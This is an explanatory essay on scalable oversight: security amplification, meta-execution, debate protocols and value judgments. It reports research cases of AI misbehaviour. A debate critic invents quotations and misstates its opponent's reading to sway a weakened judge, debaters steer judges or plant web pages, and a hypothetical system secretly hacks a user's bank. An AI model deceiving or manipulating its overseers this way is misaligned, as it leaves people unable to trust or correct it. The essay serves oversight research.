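1. A program stores the input as a tree of messages. Each message contains some text and pointers to other messages.
2. One copy of the overseer sees the top message, for example "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" It does not see what the two pointers refer to.
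3. The copy can open a pointer, create a new copy, send a question to another copy, or reply. Its questions may contain pointers that it has never opened.
4. The copies that receive these questions work in the same way, each with a share of a fixed budget of operations.
5. The program turns the final reply into an action by asking very small questions, such as what the first character of the output should be.

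The program also keeps the original of every copy, so after a copy reads a message, the system can always return to a version that the message has not affected.

Christiano illustrates the method with an imaginary overseer who fails when reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, three copies could each read one word and answer questions about it. Other copies could use those answers to work out that the sentence denies that someone is playing a game, without any copy seeing all three words together. A copy might still write the phrase while reasoning, so Christiano suggests that copies vary their wording at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation in which a copy is likely to write that exact phrase, which is probably much harder than sending it.

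Arguments are harder to handle than phrases because someone must eventually judge whether the conclusion follows. A copy could ask "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and then examine the record of how the group answered, rather than the argument itself. If the conclusion no longer seems justified, something other than the reasoning probably made the argument persuasive.

An argument might stay persuasive at every level of checking. It would convince the overseer, the record of how it did so would look sound, and so would the record of checking that record. Further rounds of amplification would not make such an argument harder to find. Christiano is unsure whether it would count as misleading, since an argument that passes every check looks much like a good one. Passing every check is less reassuring if all the copies share a false belief, because every check would rely on that belief.

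Some judgments also rest on an intuition the overseer cannot explain. The group could ask several copies versions of the question with different details, and treat the intuitive answer as only one piece of evidence. This protects against misleading wording or examples, but not against an intuition that is wrong in every version of the question.

In a note he later added to his proposal, Christiano wrote that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. He gave no reason there, but his later essay on universality and security suggests one. People can use some skills, such as translation, only on a whole input, and meta-execution includes no way to regain the skills lost when the input is split up. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written detailed criticisms of amplification, also pointed out that dividing a task into steps is similar to programming,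 so people can introduce bugs even without an attacker.

### Pieces simpler than any attack

Christiano argues that dividing questions among a group can improve security. He uses the measure of complexity he proposed for subquestions, under which a question is more complex the less likely a well-meaning person is to ask it. Suppose the simplest attack on a single person has a complexity of 60 bits, and the group can break every question above 27 bits into simpler ones without anyone reading it whole. A 60-bit attack then reaches people only in pieces of less than 60 bits, which are safe because no attack is that simple. An attacker therefore needs a more complex input to mislead the group. Building groups out of such groups should keep raising this threshold until no feasible search can find an attack.

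Christiano names five things the argument needs:

- a procedure for breaking questions down
- a suitable measure of complexity
- a reason to believe that every question above some basic level breaks into strictly simpler ones
- a reason to believe that the basic questions are safe
- a reason to believe that a group behaves cooperatively if all its members do

Meta-execution provides a procedure, but Christiano thinks the biggest uncertainty is whether it can work at all. The relay and film-review experiments, where people saw one part of a problem at a time, give some reason to doubt that it can, even without an attacker.

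The measure of complexity, which Christiano expects someone to replace, is also a weak point because a common question can still exploit a common prejudice or fear. Christiano accepts that his method could not help if an everyday phrase such as "one more" made the overseer fail.

The pieces may not always be simpler, either. A subquestion has to leave out enough that the original question is hard to guess. An attacker can make this difficult, for example by writing an input that uses a very unusual name throughout. Any subquestion that contains the name is about as rare as the original question. Replacing the name with a pointer solves this only if nobody needs to read the name.

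Developers could at least test whether the basic questions are safe. Christiano estimates that ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. He suspects that a modest effort to look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times more often than random sampling, so a team of this size could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions contain no attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he is unsure where in between attacks would start to appear.

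If a sample of 100 million random questions contained no attack, developers could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 100 million such questions are attacks. Under the definition of complexity, an attacker who can make any question at most 1,000 times more likely than in the sample would then have at most a three in 100,000 chance of success with each question. The test gives no guarantee against an attacker who can make a question a billion times more likely.

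The people who run the test also have to recognise an attack. Wei Dai objected that testers find only the weaknesses they are clever enough to find, so an AI system even slightly more capable might find others. Christiano hopes to protect only against attackers no smarter than the best AI system that the available computing power could produce. Wei Dai did not see how this made the problem easier, because the testers would still have to find every weakness such a system could find.

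A group can also act against its user even when every member means well. One copy might ask "What does the user want?", receive a description of the user's values, and then ask "What behavior is best according to those values?" The description will be slightly wrong, and the action that best satisfies it may include stopping the user from correcting the error. Christiano recommends asking what to do given a best guess at the user's values, because the answer can then allow for the chance that the guess is wrong. Even so, being sensible is not enough, because the people in the group need to know which kinds of question are dangerous.

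Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the approach, doubted that many copies of an agent with limited ability could together understand something difficult, unless they were in effect running an AI program that none of them understood. Christiano replied that he does not assume a system of aligned parts is aligned. He wants to start with agents that do no harmful optimisation and combine them in ways that add none. This answers the objection only if someone can tell which combinations add none, and Christiano said his own understanding of the problem was confused.

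### An overseer who sees only short messages

In low-bandwidth oversight, each copy of the overseer sees so little that developers could check every possible input or a large share of them. The table shows how quickly the number of possible messages grows, and how long one person would need to check them all, working 40 hours a week and spending 30 seconds on each.

| Length of message | Possible messages | What fits | Time to check them all |
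|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | About one million | Four lowercase letters | About 4 years |
| 27 bits | About 10⁸ | Two words from a list of 10,000 | About 400 years |
| 100 bits | About 10³⁰ | Seven words from the same list | About 4 × 10²⁴ years |

A team of ten could check every 20-bit message in about five months. Wei Dai's objection about smarter attackers is then much weaker, because even the most capable attacker can only choose from the same million messages. But the limit has to cover everything a copy sees before it replies. Two 20-bit messages in a row have about a trillion combinations, which would take the same team more than 400,000 years to check. The testers would also miss any message that misleads them in the same way it misleads the overseer.

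Some tasks that seem to require a wide view can still be done under such narrow limits. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what a picture showed. A debater might claim that the picture showed a cat because it had pointed ears, and then defend the claim about the ears by saying that two lines met at about 60 degrees at the tip of one. If the debaters still disagreed, the judge looked at a single pixel. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images by working upwards from pixels.

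Errors are harder to correct from such a narrow view. When translation software produces a bad sentence, a programmer can read the output at each stage and notice where it stops making sense. No copy in a low-bandwidth system can read the whole sentence. Someone who sees only two words of a question at a time may also be unable to recognise a typing error and answer the intended question.

If there were few enough possible messages, developers could record a person's answer to each one in a table and stop consulting the person. Human judgment would then be needed only to prepare the table and design the procedure that uses it. Each decision would be very small, but the designers would have to work out in advance how to interpret a request, weigh evidence and notice mistakes. Wei Dai asked why, if people act as "human transistors", the designers should not write the algorithm as a computer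 program. Christiano answered that amplification could turn an impossibly slow algorithm into a fast approximation, and that a person who sees only small inputs can still do more than hand-written rules.

### Whether corrigibility survives

Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction, but this exchange uses the word more broadly to mean trying to help users while keeping them in control. Christiano hopes that people's own sense of how to do this will pass through amplification to the trained system. Wei Dai argued that limiting how much each person sees would destroy that sense.

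Wei Dai described what he would do to be corrigible. He would build a model of the user from everything he knows about the person and about people in general, use it to interpret the request, then balance the request against the user's morals and need to stay in control. Much of this relies on knowledge he could not put into words, like a translator's skill, so he expected a narrow overseer to lose it. He therefore saw no clear way for a system to learn corrigibility safely.

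Christiano discussed an example in which a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would consider this wrong. He did not count this as a failure of corrigibility. He would have if the system had hidden the hack to avoid being corrected, or had weakened the usual ways of keeping people informed. Otherwise, he considered the hack a failure of competence that developers could probably avoid.

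Christiano therefore asks less of the initial group of overseers than Wei Dai had assumed. The group has to avoid working against the user's control and become more competent with amplification, but it need not begin with skill at modelling users or detecting ambiguity. He hopes that a system close enough to corrigible will help people notice and fix its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible over time. He calls this a basin of attraction.

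Wei Dai acknowledged that he had misunderstood the term, but pointed out that Christiano had earlier described corrigible systems as helping people clarify their preferences and keep control of their resources. Both seem to require a nearly human understanding of the user. Christiano explained that he had meant that such a system helps as well as its abilities allow.

On this definition, corrigibility might survive an overseer's narrow view, but it guarantees less. A willingness to accept correction helps only if someone notices the mistake in time and can reverse it, and an overseer who misses the ambiguity in a request has no reason to ask about it. Wei Dai also argued that a system might need superhuman speed or intelligence to learn about people from scratch, and would be either dangerous or not very useful until it had. Christiano disagreed that the danger would be unacceptable. They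 did not settle how much understanding a system needs to stay in the basin. The answer probably determines whether a very narrow overseer is good enough.

### Tests and alternatives since

Security amplification has attracted little research. One reader of Christiano's proposal later searched LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this discussion, and found only one passing mention of the idea or of meta-execution in the previous three years. Christiano had pointed out that a test would be easy to run because people can play the part of the copies. Researchers could pick a simple, harmless idea and see whether a group can make good decisions without any member encountering it, even when someone designs the inputs to expose them to it. He tried meta-execution himself in a programming project and came away more optimistic, but no published experiment appears to have measured whether meta-execution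 makes an overseer harder to mislead.

FAR.AI's essay compared the schemes by how much the trained system gains from misleading its overseer. It rated the risk high for debate and recursive reward modelling, because both train the system to win the overseer's approval. It rated the risk medium for amplification by imitation. There, the model is trained to match the group's answers and gains nothing from misleading the group, but copies of one model would have detailed information about each other's weaknesses. These ratings are subjective. The essay also forecast a 20% chance that researchers would solve the general problem of attacks on AI systems before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that they would never solve it.

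More recent work studies related problems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a chain of overseers in which each supervises a somewhat stronger system, which then supervises the next. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer on the Elo scale used in chess. The model shows how the odds of success fall as the gap grows, but not whether an input that misleads one overseer would mislead the others. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* tests oversight with a deliberately biased overseer in the word game Codenames.

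ARC, the research organisation that Christiano later founded, is working on a different approach to rare failures. It aims to analyse a trained model's internal calculations to estimate how often the model will do something unacceptable, instead of dividing inputs until they are safe. Testing on sample inputs can miss a behaviour that occurs once in a billion cases, while an estimate based on the calculations might not. ARC still needs estimation methods that work on many kinds of model and can handle the inputs that real users send. If it succeeds, developers might be able to apply the method to a model that imitates a human judge, but they could not apply it to the human.

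## Claims about the world that the judge cannot check

Even a judge who resists every manipulation can face a claim they cannot check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a debate in which one debater writes a large code change and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that a function from a library, a package of ready-made code, does not behave as the author claims. The author points to the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A judge with access to the live system can quickly settle this by looking up the version number, but without that access, better arguments from either side won't help.

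### Why a long proof is different

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. Both accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows, and rules for Bob. Alice can't avoid losing by rejecting the premises one after another, because she had to say at the start where the first mistake was.

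Irving and colleagues are unsure how reliably people can do this, but the judge at least has all the necessary information in the text. The text doesn't include the library's version number, and the judge can't work it out by reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that any computation an AI system performs could in principle be rewritten as steps a person can judge, though there may be far too many to write out. This applies to reasoning but not to observation. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin is never revealed.

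### What would settle the claim

| What would settle it | Example | The judge's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A document | Which version of a library the hospital runs | Getting access to the current record |
| A measurement | How long a server takes to process one login | Having the server and a way to time it |
| A long experiment | Whether caffeine improves students' exam results | The result arrives long after the verdict |
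| The outcome of a forecast | Whether attackers will break in within two years | Nobody can observe it yet |
| Knowledge a model absorbed in training | Whether code written in a certain style tends to fail under load | The model has no source to show |

A claim can move from one row to another during a debate. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how often a server component fails, and the hospital has about a million maintenance records. Irving and colleagues would have them halve the set of disputed records each round, as with the count of prime numbers, until one record is left after about 20 rounds. The judge can read that record and settle what the log contains. But if Bob says that technicians often forgot to log failures, the judge can't settle the dispute from the log, and someone has to inspect the servers.

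Debaters can support a forecast by describing how events would unfold, but this is weak evidence when chance plays a part. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could choose outcomes that are each plausible but almost impossible together. If Alice tells a ten-step story and picks a one-in-five outcome at each step, the whole story has a probability of about one in ten million. Her opponent, Bob, can answer with an equally plausible story that ends differently. His reply shows that such stories do not settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a fair forecast.

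Absorbed knowledge is different again because both debaters may have it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* represents it with a second oracle that can answer questions on which the human-judgment oracle returns "I don't know". Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, says that the theory requires Bob to know what Alice knows. He thinks this should hold if the two are similar models and Bob has access to Alice's thoughts or context. Alice then can't hide a fact from Bob, but he may still be unable to prove it to the judge. According to the original proposal, intentional lies would likewise be "trivial to discover if not to refute" if the debaters shared their internal activations.

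### A source that everyone can consult

In theory, one can treat facts the judge cannot check as answers from an outside source, called an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let their oracle stand for search results, sensor readings and the outputs of other programs, as well as for human judgment. Irving argues that results about debate need to *relativise*, meaning they stay true when the judge and the debaters can all question the same oracle without seeing how it works.

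The best-known theorem about questioning a single untrusted prover does not relativise. Its proof turns logic into arithmetic, writing true as 1, false as 0, "x and y" as xy, and "x or y" as 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual answers for 0 and 1, but the judge can also evaluate them at other numbers, such as 3 or 7, and uses those extra values to test the prover. Two different polynomials of degree 20 agree at no more than 20 points, so if the judge picks a point at random from a number system with 1,009 elements, the test exposes a false polynomial at least 98% of the time.

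This method fails when it relies on an outside source, because the source can answer only questions about things that exist. Suppose the source reports whether a given server has failed, and each server has an identification number made of ones and zeros. The random test might require the answer for a server with a 7 in its number, and no such server exists. Debate avoids this problem because the debaters only take turns narrowing the dispute, and at the end the judge asks the source an ordinary question.

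Relativising is a minimum requirement, and a theorem that meets it can still fail to describe real debates. The requirement matters less when the judge is a program whose code everyone can read, because the arithmetic method may then work again.

With an outside source, doubly-efficient debate could greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. If a report relies on 1,000 laboratory tests that always give the same result when repeated, the simplest protocol needs at most one real test per debate. This advantage disappears if results vary from run to run, because the protocol for random answers could require repeating the disputed test millions of times.

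The honest debater must also predict the tests correctly. If neither debater knows what the 1,000 tests would show, Bob can't tell which of Alice's figures to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run debates without human feedback after training, and trust Alice's answer unless Bob finds a flaw. Both debaters could then be wrong about a fact that has changed since training, such as the library version, unless they can look it up.

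The theorems assume that the source's answers are correct, just as they assume that human answers are. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, the debater who predicts the false reading wins. The debaters must also be unable to change the source. For example, a model that can publish web pages might write the page that the judge later finds.

### Letting the judge look

The most direct response is to give the judge a search engine, a login to the live system or a measuring instrument, though the judge may not need to use it often. In a picture game like the one Christiano played, Irving and colleagues let each debater reveal only one pixel to the judge per debate. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he in effect concedes that she is right. The same rule could let each debater demand one real measurement, as long as the debaters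 know enough to predict the result.

Access to sources helps only if the judge uses it well. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. A trained debater could also learn which searches return misleading pages and steer the debate towards those subjects. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* weakened an AI judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that its opponent had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed even though it had both texts.

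Another response is to make the debaters produce sources, which works best when the question is what a source contains. In the caffeine example from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the researcher plans to accept only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks. The judge can check from a paper whether a trial meets that condition, but can't tell from it whether its authors recorded the marks honestly.

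Genuine evidence can also mislead when someone chooses which parts to show, as verified quotations did in the reading experiments. Irving and colleagues measured this effect with handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. An honest player and a liar then chose three pixels each, and neither could fake a pixel. Accuracy rose to 74.4%, and to 88.9% when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it.

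Most of the lies that still worked involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect their rules caused this, because players could reveal only pixels that contained ink. An honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. A judge who demands sources may create the same problem, since it is often hard to find a document showing that something did not happen.

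### Testing a sample and scoring later

If a test is too slow or expensive to run every time, developers could run it on a random sample of disputes. Suppose a debater gains one point for winning with a false claim but loses P points if a test exposes it. If developers test 2% of claims, lying has a negative average payoff only when

0.02 × P > 0.98,

so P has to be more than 49. A penalty this large also hurts honest debaters when the test is wrong. If it wrongly fails 5% of true claims, an honest debater loses about 5% of her average reward.

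The results may also arrive after the model has trained on thousands of further debates. Some claims can't be sampled because testing them would cause the harm in question. For example, nobody should release a new gene into an ecosystem to find out whether the ecosystem would recover.

For forecasts, debaters can state probabilities and receive a score once the outcome is known. Under the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, a debater does best on average by reporting its real estimate. If an event has probability p and the debater states q, the average score is

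p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

where lower is better. If the true probability is 90%, a debater who says 80% scores only 0.01 worse on average than one who says 90%. It takes about 140 independent outcomes before this gap is twice as large as its typical random error.

Many forecasts are also never scored. If the hospital rejects the software change, nobody learns whether it would have failed. A debater could earn a good record on unimportant forecasts and mislead the judge on an important one. In prover-estimator debate, Bob already states probabilities, but a human answer determines the final payoff. A later outcome could in principle replace that answer, but training would have to wait for the outcome.

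### Ruling against unsupported claims

The judge can also reject claims that nobody has supported. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* makes this an explicit rule for debates about mathematics problems. One debater, Alice, may use standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. If she cites an advanced result from elsewhere, such as a theorem, a competition solution or a blog post, she must prove it in full, or the judge must treat her solution as incorrect. Nobody in the debate has a search engine or a calculator, and the judge's instructions include a warning that Alice might cite results that do not exist.

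The rule rejects some correct answers, because Alice loses if she relies on a real theorem she did not prove, even though the judge is supposed to give her the win if her final answer is right. The judge must still decide which results are standard and which are advanced. The rule applies only to Alice's solution, so Bob can cite an unproved result in his criticism, although the instructions tell the judge to assess what he says critically. The researchers used the same rule with and without a critic, so their comparison does not show how much the rule itself helped.

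In mathematics, Alice can avoid losing by writing out the missing proof. She can't do this for a claim about the speed of a server, so the same rule would be harsher in debates about facts. If 90% of debaters' unsupported factual claims are true, a judge who rejects them all would be wrong nine times out of ten, although debaters would gain nothing by inventing facts. Training under the rule would also favour conclusions that Alice can document over ones she has better reason to believe but can't document.

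A milder option is to leave the question unanswered. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accepts this when an argument is not stable enough for its protocol. Returning no answer avoids a false output but makes debate much less useful if this happens often. Irving and colleagues note that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might not notice cases where Alice should admit ignorance but Bob can't win by pointing that out.

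### One disputed measurement

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about everything in the hospital's software change except how long the new server takes to process a login. On a busy morning, staff log in ten times a second, and the server handles one login at a time. Alice says each login takes 80 milliseconds, and Bob says 110. If Alice is right, ten logins take 0.8 seconds and the server keeps up. If Bob is right, they take 1.1 seconds, so the server falls behind by a tenth of a second every second. After ten minutes, a nurse would wait about a minute to open a patient's record. Both debaters accept this arithmetic and agree that a one-minute wait is unsafe.

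The judge can't time the server. Alice cites the supplier's speed test, which shows 80 milliseconds, and Bob cites a log from a trial on one ward, which shows 110. Let a be the chance that the supplier's test would show 80 if the true figure were 110, and b the chance that the ward's log would show 110 if the true figure were 80. Suppose also that each source has a 90% chance of showing the figure it did if that figure is true, that the two sources err independently, and that the judge starts out undecided. The odds in Alice's favour are then

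(0.9 / a) × (b / 0.9) = b / a.

If a is 30% and b is 10%, the odds are one to three, so Alice has a 25% chance of being right. If a is 10% and b is 30%, she has a 75% chance. The arithmetic about logins and waiting times doesn't affect these odds. The judge has to decide which source is more likely to mislead.

More debate can help with that decision. Bob might show that hospitals measured this supplier's last four products as slower than the supplier had reported. Alice might show that the ward ran its trial on an older server. The judge can check both claims in documents, but then has to decide whether to trust those documents too. Timing a few hundred logins on a spare server would be better evidence, if the judge trusts whoever runs the test and the spare server matches the real one.

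If nobody can run that test and the sources seem equally reliable, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. The hospital rejects the change if Alice has to prove that it is safe, and approves it if Bob has to prove that it is dangerous. Someone has to choose between these rules, and the choice depends on how the hospital weighs delaying an improvement against risking a morning when nurses can't open patients' records.

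## Judgments of value and preference

The hospital could time the new server to learn how long nurses have to wait for a record, but that wouldn't show how long is too long. Alice and Bob never argued about that, because both accepted that a minute was unsafe. Other debates are about what is good, fair or wanted. Decomposition makes such questions easier only if value judgments can be split into smaller ones, as many factual questions can.

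A slide in the Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate* starts with the question of how to distribute all public health resources and ends with a claim almost anyone would accept, that saving 20 minutes of someone's life is better than saving 10 minutes, all else being equal. Because that claim concerns only one person, it does not help with comparing outcomes for different people. To set a health budget, someone must also judge whether 10 minutes each for two people are worth as much as 20 minutes for one.

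### Why a value judgment may not divide

The case against dividing value judgments has three premises:

1. People may value a whole differently from the sum of its parts.
2. How much a consideration weighs depends on the context.
3. A person may have no settled view until someone asks.

If these hold, people could answer every part sincerely without settling the whole.

Fairness illustrates the first premise. Suppose a hospital gives each of 100 operation slots to whichever patient would benefit slightly more. A reviewer might approve all 100 decisions and still object if every slot went to patients from the richer half of the town. H could add a subquestion about how the slots were shared between districts, and a clerk could answer it by counting. The premise rules out adding up separate verdicts, but it still allows decomposition if H knows which patterns to ask about and a short summary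 can describe them.

The context of a value judgment is hard to summarise. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes values as "highly sensitive to the operating context". Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. The right amount may be at least half in one community and different in another. If a small question leaves out the community, it can get an answer that is sensible in general but wrong for that community.

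The third premise causes the most serious problem. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) describes human values as latent and notes that irrelevant alternatives can change which of two options people prefer. In the theory of debate, the human-judgment oracle's answer, or the probability of each answer, depends only on the question. If it also depends on what the person heard beforehand, a debater who controls the order of the questions partly controls the answers. Order can also sway factual judgments, but a judgment that contradicts the facts is a mistake. If someone forms a preference while answering, there may be no earlier preference that would make the answer mistaken.

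### What people would conclude on reflection

Irving and Askell accept much of this. They do not expect to separate values cleanly from facts, and they expect some ways of asking to produce better answers than others. They reply that debate should aim at the answer people would give if they knew all the relevant facts, had help avoiding their biases and could think for as long as they liked. They equate this with the philosophical concept of reflective equilibrium.

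With this target, the debaters bring up considerations and the judge reconsiders the original question in light of them, so the considerations do not have to add up to a complete answer. Irving and Askell think that asking whether someone prefers A to B given a particular argument may produce better answers than asking for the preference alone.

One proposal is to test whether debate helps judges set aside a known bias. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. In a debate over whether to call an applicant back, an argument that relied on the name might look obviously racist, and some judges would then set their bias aside. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves a call, but most people agree that the name should not matter.

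Irving and Askell acknowledge that this reply has limits. Reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people, whose moral judgments also draw on intuition and emotion. Debate could also strengthen a judge's bias if the judge welcomes arguments that appeal to that bias. They suspect that debate improves the judgments of people above some threshold of ability and worsens the judgments of people below it, but they do not know which side most people are on.

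### Twenty patients or a screening programme

Suppose a health authority has £1 million to spend on one of two programmes. A new drug would give 20 people with a fatal illness ten more years each, for a total of 200 years. Blood-pressure screening would give 10,000 people an average of about 18 days each, for a total of 500 years. Alice argues for the drug and Bob for the screening.

Alice points out that Bob's total assumes everyone will attend. Records from earlier programmes show that only half do, so the screening would give 250 years. The judge can check the records, and their contents do not depend on anyone's values. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers some evidence that narrowing a dispute in this way helps. In its method, AI consultants work together to reduce a disagreement to claims that a weaker judge can verify, which raised judges' accuracy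 by 12.9% on average.

The judge still has to compare the two groups. Let w be the number of years from screening that the judge would give up for one year of life for a patient who is already ill. The judge should choose the drug if

200 × w > 250,

so w has to be more than 1.25. With Bob's original figure, it had to be more than 2.5. The facts determine the threshold, but they do not determine w.

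Debate can sometimes reveal a factual mistake behind the weight. Suppose the judge puts w at 2, partly because they think 18 days hardly matter to anyone. Bob shows that this average is misleading, because about 25 people would avoid a fatal stroke and live ten years longer, while nearly everyone else would gain nothing. The judge's reason for discounting the screening was false, so w may fall.

This supports Irving and Askell's reply, because the judge now has a better-informed view than a direct question would have produced. The judge must still decide whether a patient who is already ill has a stronger claim than someone nobody can yet identify, and no record settles that. Alice can say that the authority would be abandoning people it knows, and Bob can say that the 25 deaths from stroke would be just as bad. If the judge reaches the same view whichever argument comes first, the judge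 has a reflective answer that debate can draw out, but if the view depends on who spoke last, the debate has partly created the preference it was supposed to reveal.

### One person's preference

Some value questions concern only what one person wants. In Irving and Askell's version of the holiday debate, one debater objects that Bali is too hot, and the other replies, "You prefer too hot to too cold." The judge is the one going on the holiday, so they can settle whether they prefer heat, and experts have no standing to overrule them. The judge does not have the same authority over how hot Bali is in January, or whether they will enjoy the trip as much as they expect.

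Here the person's answer can serve as the standard of correctness, as the formal theory assumes. The main danger is that a debater changes the person's preference in order to win. Voudouris and colleagues ask how interacting with AI systems changes people's values, and point out that new technology has often changed them before. A judge who comes to love hot weather after weeks of clever persuasion may report the new preference sincerely. Whether it should count depends partly on whether the judge would approve of how it came about.

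### When the judges disagree

The health budget affects many people, and they may still disagree after hearing every argument. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) observes that reasonable people differ over which reasons matter and how strong they are. Suppose 100 residents hear the full debate and settle on these weights:

| Weight on a year for someone already ill | Residents | Choice if everyone attended | Choice if half attend |
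|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | 45 | Screening | Screening |
| Between 1.25 and 2.5 | 20 | Screening | Drug |
| Above 2.5 | 35 | Drug | Drug |

Correcting the attendance figure turns a 65–35 majority for screening into a 55–45 majority for the drug, but only 20 residents change their choice. The other 80 still disagree with one another about which to choose, even though they agree about the facts.

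Whoever picks the judges now has a lot of influence. A panel drawn from families of people with the fatal illness would probably choose the drug, and one drawn from stroke survivors might not. Random selection is fairer, but with five residents chosen at random there would still be about a 41% chance of a majority for screening. A larger panel would match the residents' majority more reliably. The extra members would not make the panel more likely to be right, as they would if it were checking the hospital's clock, unless there is some reason to think the majority's weights are correct.

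In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues list plural and contested values separately from biased judgment. Biased judgments need correcting, but sincere differences in values may not. They argue that human judgments enter at every stage of training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems, and that the central challenge is to amplify these judgments while keeping them reliable. When values conflict, someone must also decide whose judgments to amplify.

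Alignment researchers have given this decision less attention than the techniques. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analyses 94 alignment papers and argues that the field has neglected the questions of what human values are and whose values should count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

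Averaging the judges' answers can hide the conflict. If half the residents have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 4, the average is 2.5, which no resident has. A model trained on that average would recommend the drug with no sign that half the town objects. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that one moderate answer can conceal groups of judgments based on incompatible values.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and that everyone with a stake has negotiated. For the budget, that might mean agreeing on w before any debate. The judge would then apply an agreed rule, which is easier to check than a personal weight. People would still have to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails.

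Irving and Askell also expect disagreement to persist after reflection. They suggest that an AI system that detects it should choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or wait for people to deliberate further. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback for long-term safety, but give the exception of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve one way or the other. The health authority's position is closer to the driver's, because patients in both groups may die if it leaves the £1 million unspent for a year.

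### Philosophical questions and the comparison with Newton

For some questions, nobody has an answer known to be reliable. Suppose the authority could instead fund research that would mainly help people born a century from now. Philosophers have long disputed how much those people's years should count, and polling more residents would not resolve it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that cast doubt on our values because of their evolutionary origins. If such arguments succeed, even a value that nearly everyone shares might be unreliable. Similarly, *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes research that resembles philosophy as harder to evaluate than other science, and as an area where people have a worse record.

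Wei Dai raised this problem with Irving in 2025, in comments under the debate safety case. He feared that debate would give human judges, or models simulating them, questions far from those they are used to. A judge might answer an unfamiliar question in a confused way, or a debater might find an input that works like a jailbreak. People can deal with unfamiliar questions by doing philosophy, but this is slow, and models may not easily learn the skill through machine learning.

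Irving broadly agreed. He hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from questions people answer well. Researchers could also formalise part of a subject, check the formal version against human judgment on familiar cases, and then ask people fewer questions. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could quickly become confident in such a formalisation. He cited decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, as formal proposals that looked good at first but turned out to have flaws.

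Irving replied that both theories remain useful within limits, just as Newtonian physics is useful even though it is wrong. But Wei Dai thought it would be disastrous for a debate to use Newtonian physics as its oracle for every question about physics, especially with adversaries around.

Newton's formula understates an object's kinetic energy by less than 1% at a tenth of the speed of light, but at nine-tenths of the speed of light the true energy is about 3.2 times what the formula gives. Bob can win by steering the debate towards high speeds and appealing to the oracle if Alice states the true figure.

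Irving answered that people can know where a theory stops being reliable before they have a better one. Physicists know the speeds and distances at which they have tested Newton's laws. Even if the AI systems understand relativity and the judge does not, a debater could argue that the question lies outside the tested range, and the judge could decline to answer. This would limit what people could use the AI systems for. Irving thought the limit might be tolerable unless success required perfect answers, for example because AI systems were competing against one another.

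The reply works only if there is something like speed to measure. People might distrust their moral intuitions about enormous populations or tiny probabilities, but they have no agreed scale for measuring how far a case is from the ones they handle well. Wei Dai also thought that the philosophical conclusions people reach depend on the path they take, because they accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He hoped that human progress in philosophy was real, but suspected that it could not withstand much outside pressure. A judge who has accepted a bad argument may also misjudge where the safe range ends.

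Another participant distinguished questions whose true answers take a lot of work to find from questions with no true answer, where people can only weigh their intuitions against each other. He put ethics and decision theory in the second group, and considered the choice of how to deliberate separate from the technical task of making debate work. On this view, debate would not need to find moral truths, but a trained debater could still influence the deliberation.

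### Experiments without a correct answer

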